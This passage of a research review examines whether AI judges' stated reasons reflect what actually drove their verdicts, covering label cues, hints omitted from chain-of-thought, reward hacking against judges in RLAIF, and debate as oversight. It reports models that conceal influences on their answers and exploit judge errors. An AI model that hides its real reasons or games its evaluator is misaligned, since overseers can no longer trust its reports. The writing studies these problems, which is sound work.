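Counting flips misses cases where a cue affects only the explanation. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for these with five small open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document under five conditions:

1. Neither summary has a source label.
2. Labels attribute the first summary to a language model and the second to an older summarising program.
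3. The labels are the other way round.
4. The summaries carry official-looking badges that contain no useful information.
5. The judge gives a verdict with false labels, then sees the correct ones and can revise it.

In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so neither should have been clearly better. The supposedly true labels were therefore wrong about one of the two summaries. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties.

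To detect a change in the explanation, Tapwal and colleagues keep only the pairs where the judge gives the same verdict with false labels as with none. They turn the two explanations into embeddings and calculate

distance = (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the embeddings. Identical explanations score 0, unrelated ones about 0.5 and exactly opposite ones 1. The average over all the pairs is the explanation drift. If a judge called a summary "more complete" without labels and praised its "sophisticated language-model phrasing" with them, the drift would reveal a change that the verdict did not.

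The reported average drift of 0.75 to 0.81 is hard to believe. By the paper's formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which is halfway between unrelated and exactly opposite. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should usually be fairly similar, so the figures may come from a different formula.

Even a reliable drift measure can't distinguish a new reason from new wording, so Tapwal and colleagues also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label-favoured summary or of the other one. For Mistral-7B, about 43 percent of the explanations were closer to the description of the label-favoured summary even though the verdict hadn't changed. The figure was 25 to 35 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and at most about 10 percent for the other three judges. These results are more informative than drift alone, but they depend on how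 well the embeddings capture such differences in meaning.

### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages as evidence but giving no verdict. The program locks the notes so the judge can't edit them. The judge then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the scores determine the ranking. The final justification has to refer to the locked notes.

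The table compares this with asking directly for a verdict and a short explanation. It gives Gemma-2-9B's results on 1,000 comparisons:

| Condition | Direct verdict: first / second / tie | Evidence first: first / second / tie |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 540 / 460 / 0 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| True labels | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| False labels | 800 / 200 / 0 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Meaningless badges | 960 / 40 / 0 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

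With direct verdicts, labels clearly changed Gemma's choices, but their content mattered much less. False labels moved Gemma's verdicts towards the first summary, when they should have moved them towards the second if Gemma had simply favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label. Mistral, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B each chose the first summary exactly as often with false labels as with true ones, so by the measure in *The Silent Judge*, swapping the labels had no net effect on these three judges, even though adding labels had a large effect.

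When the judges wrote the evidence first, the results stayed nearly constant, mostly because the judges declared so many ties. Without labels, they declared ties in 82 to 94 percent of comparisons. Ties were usually appropriate for these pairs, but they left few verdicts for a label to change. Testing pairs with a clear winner would show whether writing the evidence first makes judges more careful or just reluctant to choose.

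Writing the evidence first also made judges less likely to revise their verdicts. After the correct labels replaced the false ones, judges changed 5 to 22 percent of the verdicts they had reached this way, compared with 76 to 85 percent of their direct verdicts. Judges probably changed some of the direct verdicts because they had been corrected. Mistral chose the first summary every time with either set of labels, yet it changed its verdict in 76 percent of cases when the labels changed partway through. Wu's judges also often switched when he asked them to reconsider.

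Better evidence for the remedy comes from a test in which Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. When judges gave direct verdicts, between 30 and 55 percent of their explanations reflected the padding. That fell to between 15 and 26 percent when the evidence came first, but rose to between 48 and 70 percent when judges were only told to consider the four criteria. A criterion such as completeness may have given judges a legitimate-sounding reason to reward the extra text.

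The locked notes don't guarantee faithfulness. The labels are in the prompt when the judge writes its notes, so they can influence which passages it quotes. The summaries also stay in the prompt during scoring, so the judge could still use them despite being instructed to ignore them. A stricter version would hide the labels and give the notes to a separate model for scoring, one that never sees the summaries. The scores would then have to be based on the notes, although a bias could still have affected what the judge wrote in them.

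### Does ignoring cues make a judge faithful?

Tapwal and colleagues say that a judge's explanations can be reliable only if cues don't affect its verdicts, but that this alone doesn't make them reliable. A judge that always picks the first answer would pass every label-swapping test, since swapping labels doesn't change the order of the answers, and it could still cite accuracy to explain each verdict.

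Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two properties of a judge:

S = P(verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter)

R = P(verdict changes after a change that should matter)

A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes it after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is possible, so tests with irrelevant cues cannot establish how a judge responds to relevant changes, no matter how many are run.

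Chen and colleagues asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and made small edits to the claims. People decided which edits were relevant, meaning that they changed the right verdict. Chen and colleagues set the judges' thresholds so that the judges kept their verdicts after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. With these thresholds, the judges kept their verdicts after an average of 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

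All seven judges responded more often to claims that exaggerated how many cases a finding covered than to claims that exaggerated its certainty, with an average gap of 0.121. For example, if a study found that a method may improve performance in one river basin, a writer could exaggerate by claiming improvement in all basins, or by replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves". A judge that cites "calibrated claims" as its reason may therefore be checking only part of what that phrase suggests.

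High scores on both measures would make a judge more trustworthy, but its explanations could still be unfaithful. It might notice every exaggeration but attribute its verdict to poor grammar. Conversely, a judge that picks an answer because of an expert label, and says so, is faithful even though it fails the test with irrelevant cues.

### Hints missing from written reasoning

Language models also leave influences out of their reasoning when they answer ordinary questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, cited by Tapwal and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often relied on hidden cues and omitted them from their step-by-step reasoning. Later experiments put a suggested answer in the prompt as a hint and compared the results with and without it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reasoning models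 revealed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

The newer results vary more. The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. The paper also cites an experiment in which training that rewarded only correct answers, and so gave no reward for mentioning a hint, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

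The results also depend on whether researchers read a reasoning model's thinking or only its final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares how often the two mention a hint:

| Model | Thinking mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

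GPT-OSS-120B nearly always mentions hints in its thinking, but someone who saw only its answers would conclude that it never mentions them. Marioriyad and colleagues searched only the short reasons that judges returned with their verdicts. Searching a reasoning judge's thinking might turn up many more mentions of the cue, though the ethnicity results are a reason not to treat every mention as evidence of influence.

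It is hard to tell how faithfully the strongest current models report their reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't systematically include it in its safety framework reports.

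### Giving the judge its reason

In constitutional AI, the judge's prompt contains a principle to apply, so the judge doesn't have to come up with a reason. If the principle decides the verdict, we know the reason in advance. But a judge can also read the principle and still choose the answer it would have preferred without it. Some prompts leave room for this. When Clifford and colleagues had models apply principles to pairs, they told the models to be decisive and, "When uncertain, choose the one that fits better overall."

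In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges follow the criteria they are given. For each of 10,794 Arena comparisons on creative and everyday topics, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would favour answer A and another that would favour answer B, without seeing which answer the voter had chosen. Judges then compared the same two answers under each set. A judge with its own fixed preference would be right under only one set.

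| Judge | Criteria favour the voter's choice | Criteria favour the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, no criteria | 59.5% | 40.5% |

The percentages are the share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer the criteria favoured. The criteria had a large effect, but every judge followed them less often when they went against the voter's choice.

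A simple model gives a rough idea of how often the criteria decided the verdict. Suppose they decide a share f of the verdicts, and the judge's own taste decides the rest. If that taste matches the voter's with probability t, then

accuracy when the criteria agree with the voter = f + (1 − f)t

accuracy when they disagree = f + (1 − f)(1 − t)

Adding the two gives 1 + f, so f is about 0.85 for GPT-4.1, 0.78 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.65 for Qwen3-4B. The model also implies that Qwen's own preferences match the voter's 61 percent of the time, close to the 59.5 percent Qwen scored with no criteria. This gives the model some support, although real judges may also misread criteria or combine them with their own preferences.

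Training can nearly remove the difference. Jia and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B on criteria paired with the answers they favoured, and it scored 97.0 and 97.5 percent on the two tests. When the researchers made the criteria conflict by replacing a minority of them with ones that favoured the other answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the harder test fell from 89.3 to 72.1 percent.

Details that shouldn't matter can also affect how a judge applies a criterion. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes judges that scored answers on a numbered scale with a written description of each level. The researchers reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, then converted the scores back to the original scale. The reversal affected every judge to some degree, even after allowing for differences between repeated runs.

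The choice of judge can affect verdicts more than the instructions do. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were correct. A more detailed prompt reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, so the models differed mainly in how they treated doubtful cases.

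Another check is to ask the judge to score each criterion separately as well as giving an overall verdict. Researchers can then fit a formula that predicts the verdict from the judge's own scores:

verdict = β₀ + β₁ · score₁ + β₂ · score₂ + … + error

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which such formulas explained 74 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A low figure suggests that something other than the listed criteria affected the verdict, but a high figure is harder to interpret because judges, like annotators, may give the response they prefer high scores on every criterion.

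### When the criteria don't decide

Even a judge that follows its criteria exactly may need a further reason to choose between two answers. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers about how to get to a campus. Answer A offers two options and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option and is shorter. If A's two qualities have a weight of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin.

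If the criteria don't specify weights, they support choosing an option only if it wins under every permitted weighting. Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion* when a judge picks a winner without this support and doesn't state the extra assumption it needed.

To test for this, they gave six open-weight judges only a list showing which answer was better on each of five criteria, without the answers themselves. Under the prompt's rules, the judges could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they had to call the result undetermined. The rules explicitly banned choosing an answer because it was better on more criteria.

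With their reasoning modes off, all six judges were right whenever one answer was at least as good on every criterion or the two were equal. But in 1,345 comparisons where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner 9 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the judge. Pan and colleagues swapped the A and B labels to see which choices were stable. All 577 stable choices favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, although the prompt had banned choosing by that rule.

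Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. In a larger test, three judge models with reasoning on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 verdicts on conflicting criteria. This is good evidence that a capable judge can follow a precise rule when someone else has already scored the criteria.

The problem returned when judges had to read the actual answers. With no rule for resolving conflicts, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol left out the assumption behind its choice in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicting cases. Restoring the explicit rule didn't solve the problem on answers that people had rated. Pan and colleagues used pairs where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, and GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. One of the open-weight reasoning judges did so in 25 of 29. These judges may not have applied the rule, or they may have scored the criteria differently from the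 people and found no conflict to declare.

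## Do AI judges that agree with people agree for the same reasons?

Developers usually test an AI judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's labels, but the judge can choose the same answer as a person for a different reason. For example, it might pick the correct answer to a question about boiled eggs only because of the answer's length.

A choice between two answers is also easy to get right by luck. Suppose a judge finds the annotator's reason in 60 pairs out of 100, gets all of those right, and guesses on the other 40. About 20 guesses will be right, so the judge will be 80 percent accurate, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky. If a is the judge's accuracy and all its mistakes are unlucky guesses, then

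lucky share of correct verdicts = (1 − a) / a

Maths problems with numerical answers leave much less room for luck, because a wrong derivation seldom ends in the right number.

### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that includes annotators' written explanations. They tested AI judges that write a critique of the two answers before giving a verdict, and compared each critique with the human one. The last column below applies the guessing formula to each judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3.

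| Judge | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Lucky share if all mistakes were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 24% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 44.24% | 54% |

The third column gives percentages of correct verdicts, so Gemini's 26.10 percent is about 21 percent of all its verdicts. Guessing alone could produce rates of roughly this size, although the formula is too simple to fit any of the judges exactly. The researchers found that models very rarely reached the right answer through an invalid solution on MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

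In one example, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The human annotator preferred answer A because answer B contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The AI judge also chose A, but said that both answers were factually correct and that A was better structured.

To compare two critiques, a language model extracts the key arguments from each, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the annotator identified a fatal error, only that error counts. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer. The program then calculates

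precision = matches / judge's arguments

recall = matches / annotator's arguments

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotator rejected answer B about eggs because three weeks is dangerously long. A judge gives that reason and adds that A is more detailed and better organised. If the matching model counts all three as key arguments, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. In training, the researchers accept only critiques with an F1 above 0.5, so they would reject this one even though it includes the annotator's reason. If their measurements used the same cut-off, some of the "flawed" critiques may have included the annotator's reason along with too many others.

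The researchers checked the matching on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the judges under test, agreed with 45 of the labels when it matched the critiques against human ones, but with only 36 when it assessed them directly. The human critiques clearly helped, but the sample is so small that the matching's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent.

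### How much depends on the comparison

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, also used HelpSteer3 but found a flawed critique behind only 12.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' explanations into a reference and check whether the judge's critique covered the reference's decisive points. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of any judge, at 5.6 percent, but it was grading its own critiques against references it had written.

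Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid reasons can support the same verdict. They think this matters little in practice, because the strongest models mostly agree with the reference reasons. But those models may agree partly because they resemble the model that wrote the references. Two other datasets contain labels without explanations. For these, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons after seeing the labels, so a match doesn't show whether a judge shares any annotator's reason.

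*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) compared how AI judges and clinicians decided whether a chatbot's answer to a patient left out important information. When both called an answer incomplete, the judge fully identified the clinician's concern 24.6 percent of the time and partly identified it 45.2 percent of the time. In the remaining 30.2 percent, it gave an entirely different reason.

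One of these answers was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reasons concerned missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. A program that revised the answer using the judge's reasons would still leave out the clinician's warning.

These judges barely distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.66, so many of the shared verdicts probably arose by chance. A more accurate judge might share more of the clinicians' reasons. The figures also depend on GPT-5 Mini, which compared the explanations and was one of the three models used as judges.

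### Comparing reasons one at a time

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to split the human explanations for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into lists of three to seven separate reasons. Each AI judge then listed a fixed number of its own reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and gave a verdict.

A language model scored how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a broad remark couldn't count several times. For each pair,

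rationale consistency = total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of human reasons

The researchers then averaged this over all pairs.

For example, a user asked for adverts for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human list had four points:

- Answer A left out the name.
- Answer A used hashtags.
- Answer A exceeded the limit.
- Answer B left out the idea of playing in advance.

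OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both agreed with the annotators that B was better. o3 made three of the four points, for a score of 75 percent. o3-mini made none of them. It praised B's emoji and the heading that described B's adverts as under 100 characters, but didn't check how long A's were.

Some of the 19 models had similar accuracy but very different consistency. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower consistency than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the combination of high accuracy and low consistency "deceptive alignment", although their experiment doesn't test whether a judge intends to deceive anyone.

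The scores barely changed when a different model matched the reasons, and the ranking of judges stayed similar on 207 pairs of creative writing labelled by other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). But a stable score can still be a poor measure of why people chose an answer. GPT-5's instructions were to keep only specific problems with the answers and drop vague remarks, so an annotator who just found one answer warmer would contribute nothing to the list. The lists also combine several annotators' explanations and leave out points on which the annotators contradict each other.

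Some listed points can't be reasons for the verdict. The last point about the adverts describes a fault in B, the answer the annotators preferred. o3 received credit for mentioning it, even though it counts against their choice.

It is also hard to know what a good score would be without comparing one annotator's reasons with another's. People can differ widely even when they only rate someone else's reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated how comprehensive AI models' reasoning was on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement was 0.09, barely above chance. Three AI judges agreed with one another more (0.41), but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they share people's standards.

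### Training judges on human reasons

Both groups also used the human explanations to train judges. For each pair, the judge writes eight critiques with verdicts, and training makes the judge more likely to write the ones with above-average rewards.

When training their judge, Wang, Wang and colleagues give it 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct verdict whose critique doesn't match the human critique, and up to 2 for a correct verdict whose critique does. Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, they trained a second model to predict the extra points for a matching critique, and kept retraining it as the judge's critiques changed.

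With the bonus, their 7-billion-parameter judge was more accurate on all seven test sets. The paper reports that average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 64.8 percent, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4, so the gain was probably about two points. The researchers then trained one chatbot with this judge and another with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone. The first chatbot won 52 percent of comparisons with the second and lost 39 percent, averaged over four AI evaluators.

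Wang, Liu and colleagues use a stricter reward:

reward = average precision × correctness

Correctness is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate average precision, a program goes down the judge's list and stops at each reason that matches a human one. It records the share of reasons so far that match, adds up these shares, and divides the total by the number of human reasons. With two human reasons, the rewards are:

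| Positions of matching reasons | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Correct | (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 |
| 2 and 3 | Correct | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 |
| 1 only | Correct | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| None | Correct | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Wrong | 0 |

The judge gets a higher reward for listing the human reasons first, but adding weak reasons at the end doesn't lower its reward. A list with matches at positions 1 and 3 still scores 0.83 if ten irrelevant reasons follow, and any extra guess might match a human reason. F1 discourages this because irrelevant reasons lower precision. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, their judge learned to write too many criticisms. Even with F1, it eventually began repeating the same criticism during long training.

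The stricter reward improved verdicts as well as reasons. Compared with training on verdicts alone, it raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 84.9 to 87.1 percent on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences between answers. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, accuracy rose from 75.7 to 82.0 percent. The effect on consistency was as follows:

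| Test pairs | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's stated reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. When training also rewarded the reasons, that share fell to almost zero. On creative writing, the judge trained on reasons was only 1.4 points more consistent than before training. It may have learned mainly which faults HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

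### Does the judge use the reasons it gives?

People often don't know why they chose an answer, so even a perfect match between a judge's reasons and those an annotator wrote down wouldn't show that the judge shares the reasons that led to the annotator's choice.

The judge may not use the reasons it lists. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the judge is prompted during training to predict which answer human experts will favour and to list its reasons. A judge that always picks the longer answer could still list the factual errors that annotators usually complain about. Comparing its list with theirs wouldn't reveal that it chose by length, just as judges' justifications often didn't reveal the effect of a date label.

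Some of the training results show that a judge's verdicts don't always follow from the reasons it gives. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. When they rewarded only the verdicts, the judge's reasons got worse, but its accuracy in training kept up with that of the judge rewarded for both. It evidently didn't need to list good reasons to reach correct verdicts on the training pairs.

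The gains on JudgeBench are better evidence that training on reasons changes how a judge decides. Learning to sound like an annotator wouldn't by itself help a judge tell working code from broken code, so the training probably taught it to check answers more carefully. But the gains don't show that any particular reason the judge lists decided its verdict.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when the prompt told them to give a verdict without an explanation. Writing an explanation first may help because the judge relies on its content, or just because it gives the model more computation before it decides. Rewriting a reason partway through the explanation, then letting the judge continue to a verdict, would help separate these possibilities.

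Training a chatbot on a judge's scores provides another kind of evidence, because the chatbot learns what the judge rewards. Lai and colleagues trained one chatbot with the judge RRM-32B and another with Qwen3-14B. The judges were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7 and 74.1 percent), but 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, compared with 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's. Both chatbots earned steadily higher rewards during training, but on independent tests the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B was therefore rewarding something other than quality, as its higher rate of flawed critiques had partly indicated.

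Across the seven judges used for training, the share of verdicts that were correct and had a matching critique correlated with the chatbots' performance at 0.947, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. But the difference depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are about 0.90 and 0.81. Six judges are too few to tell whether checking the reasons as well as the verdicts predicts a chatbot's performance any better than checking the verdicts alone.

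## What can debate reveal about the reasons for a preference?

In a debate, two language models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The debaters can point out things the judge might miss when writing a critique alone.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Someone who could not have found the flaw in a long answer may still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

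In the egg example, one debater would defend "up to one week" and the other "about three weeks". The second might say that raw eggs easily keep for three weeks, and the first could reply that boiled eggs spoil sooner. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

### The right answer or the annotator's reason

The debate about eggs could show that answer A is better, but not why an annotator chose it. To find that out, the debaters would need a different question, such as whether the annotator chose A for its accuracy or its length, and different evidence, such as the annotator's other labels.

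Most experiments on debate test whether it leads to the right answer. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024), for example, describes a system in which AI advocates argue before a verdict is given, and measures the system's success by its agreement with human judgements. But the comparisons of critiques showed that a judge can agree with people for different reasons.

Bayes' rule shows what arguments can and can't add when the question is about the annotator:

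P(reason | label) ∝ P(label | reason) × P(reason)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Correctness, length and safety advice each gave answer A a 0.88 chance of winning, so P(label | reason) is the same for all three, and the label doesn't change their relative odds. A persuasive debater may still convince the judge that correctness was the reason, but only by changing P(reason), the judge's opinion of what annotators usually care about.

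Debate can still help by raising a reason nobody had considered, or by pointing the judge to other labels that favour one reason over another.

Debate may also be less useful for identifying an annotator's reason because neither the judge nor the debaters can see it. In earlier experiments, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects, or none, when the judge could see the same material. Debaters arguing about an annotator's reason have no such passage to quote.

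### Personas that argue about a pair

The closest work to a debate about reasons is Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*. They argue that Inverse Constitutional AI misses much of the nuance in complex decisions because it explains each comparison in a single pass. Their method works as follows:

1. Language models play several personas, which hold a structured debate about a comparison.
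2. The method gathers the competing reasons that the personas put forward.
3. It derives a constitution from these reasons.
4. A judge uses the constitution to predict preferences. One kind of judge is a language model and the other is a decision tree.

For the egg question, a food inspector might praise A's warning, a busy cook might want only the storage time, and a teacher might like full sentences. A single model asked to explain the label might have given accuracy as the only reason.

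Kingslin and colleagues tested the method on creative work, where people may weigh many qualities at once. They used two benchmarks, MuCE-Pref and LitBench. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the dataset behind MuCE-Pref, called MuCE, which has more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 psychological tests of creativity. LitBench's human judgements come from Reddit stories. Averaged across tasks, Democratic ICAI predicted preferences better than both the principle-based methods and prompts that asked a model to deliberate. Language models acting as annotators also preferred its constitutions.

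Kingslin and colleagues call the result a "more faithful preference structure". Better prediction is some evidence for that, since a constitution that misses an important reason should predict worse. But features that are confounded with the real reasons can predict equally well. Unlike the labels that Findeis and colleagues built around cats and lemon ice cream, these labels have no planted reasons to check the constitution against. Average prediction can also improve even if debate makes no difference on some tasks.

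A longer list of candidate reasons is also likely to include more that fit the labels by chance. Suppose a principle has nothing to do with the labels and matches each one with probability one half. Its chance of matching at least 60 out of 100 is about 3 percent. Among 20 such principles, we would expect fewer than one to do that well, but among 200 we would expect about six. The more reasons a debate produces, the more important it is for researchers to check them on labels they haven't used yet.

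The choice of personas affects which reasons come up. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues varied the age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality of AI debaters across 131 moral dilemmas about relationships. These traits affected both the debaters' initial positions and the debates' outcomes. If none of the personas is a busy cook, for example, the debaters might never mention brevity, even if brevity had decided half the labels.

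The debaters' own beliefs may affect which reasons sound strongest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports this effect in an experiment on subjective questions, in which researchers measured the models' beliefs before the debates. If the effect carries over to debates about labels, a reason may win because the debating model finds it sensible, regardless of whether it was the annotator's reason.

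Language models' preference for the new constitutions is also weak evidence that those constitutions give the reasons behind the choices. Like the people surveyed by Bell and colleagues, a model can favor a list of principles without any information about whether anyone used it to choose.

### When a critic helps the judge

Debates about which answer is correct are easier to evaluate because researchers can check the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule behind a grid of coloured squares.

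One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and the two exchange arguments for two rounds. Neither has to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model, the judge, reads the solution and the arguments and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the judge reads only what the proposer writes.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions. Macro-F1 penalises judges that approve everything. If 74 percent of solutions are correct, such a judge has 74 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 42 percent.

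| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

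The gains are relative to consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, although the first judge's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes for the other two could easily be chance. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

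In all five pairings, the debater was better than the judge at solving the tasks, so that alone doesn't explain why debate succeeded in some pairings and failed in others. In the three successes, the critic was also better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two failures, the critic had almost no such advantage. The judges in those two pairings also did much less checking once a critic was present, and tended to summarise the disagreement without testing it. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, and five pairings are too few to tell which matters more.

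Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a developer who just wants a label.

If the same conditions apply to debates about annotators, the critic would have to be better than the judge at identifying the annotator's reason for a label. That seems unlikely if both have seen only two answers and the label. A critic that had also studied the annotator's other labels might have an advantage. For example, it could object that the annotator had picked the shorter answer in nine of ten earlier pairs, and the judge could check those pairs.

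### Arguments trained to win

The debaters in that experiment had no training in debate. Training could make their arguments more informative, or just better at persuading the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the effect of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

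Researchers trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles. As Alice, it solved a difficult maths problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers kept the judge fixed throughout training and used the true answers only to measure the results.

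For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob, and trained another version on the true answers.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

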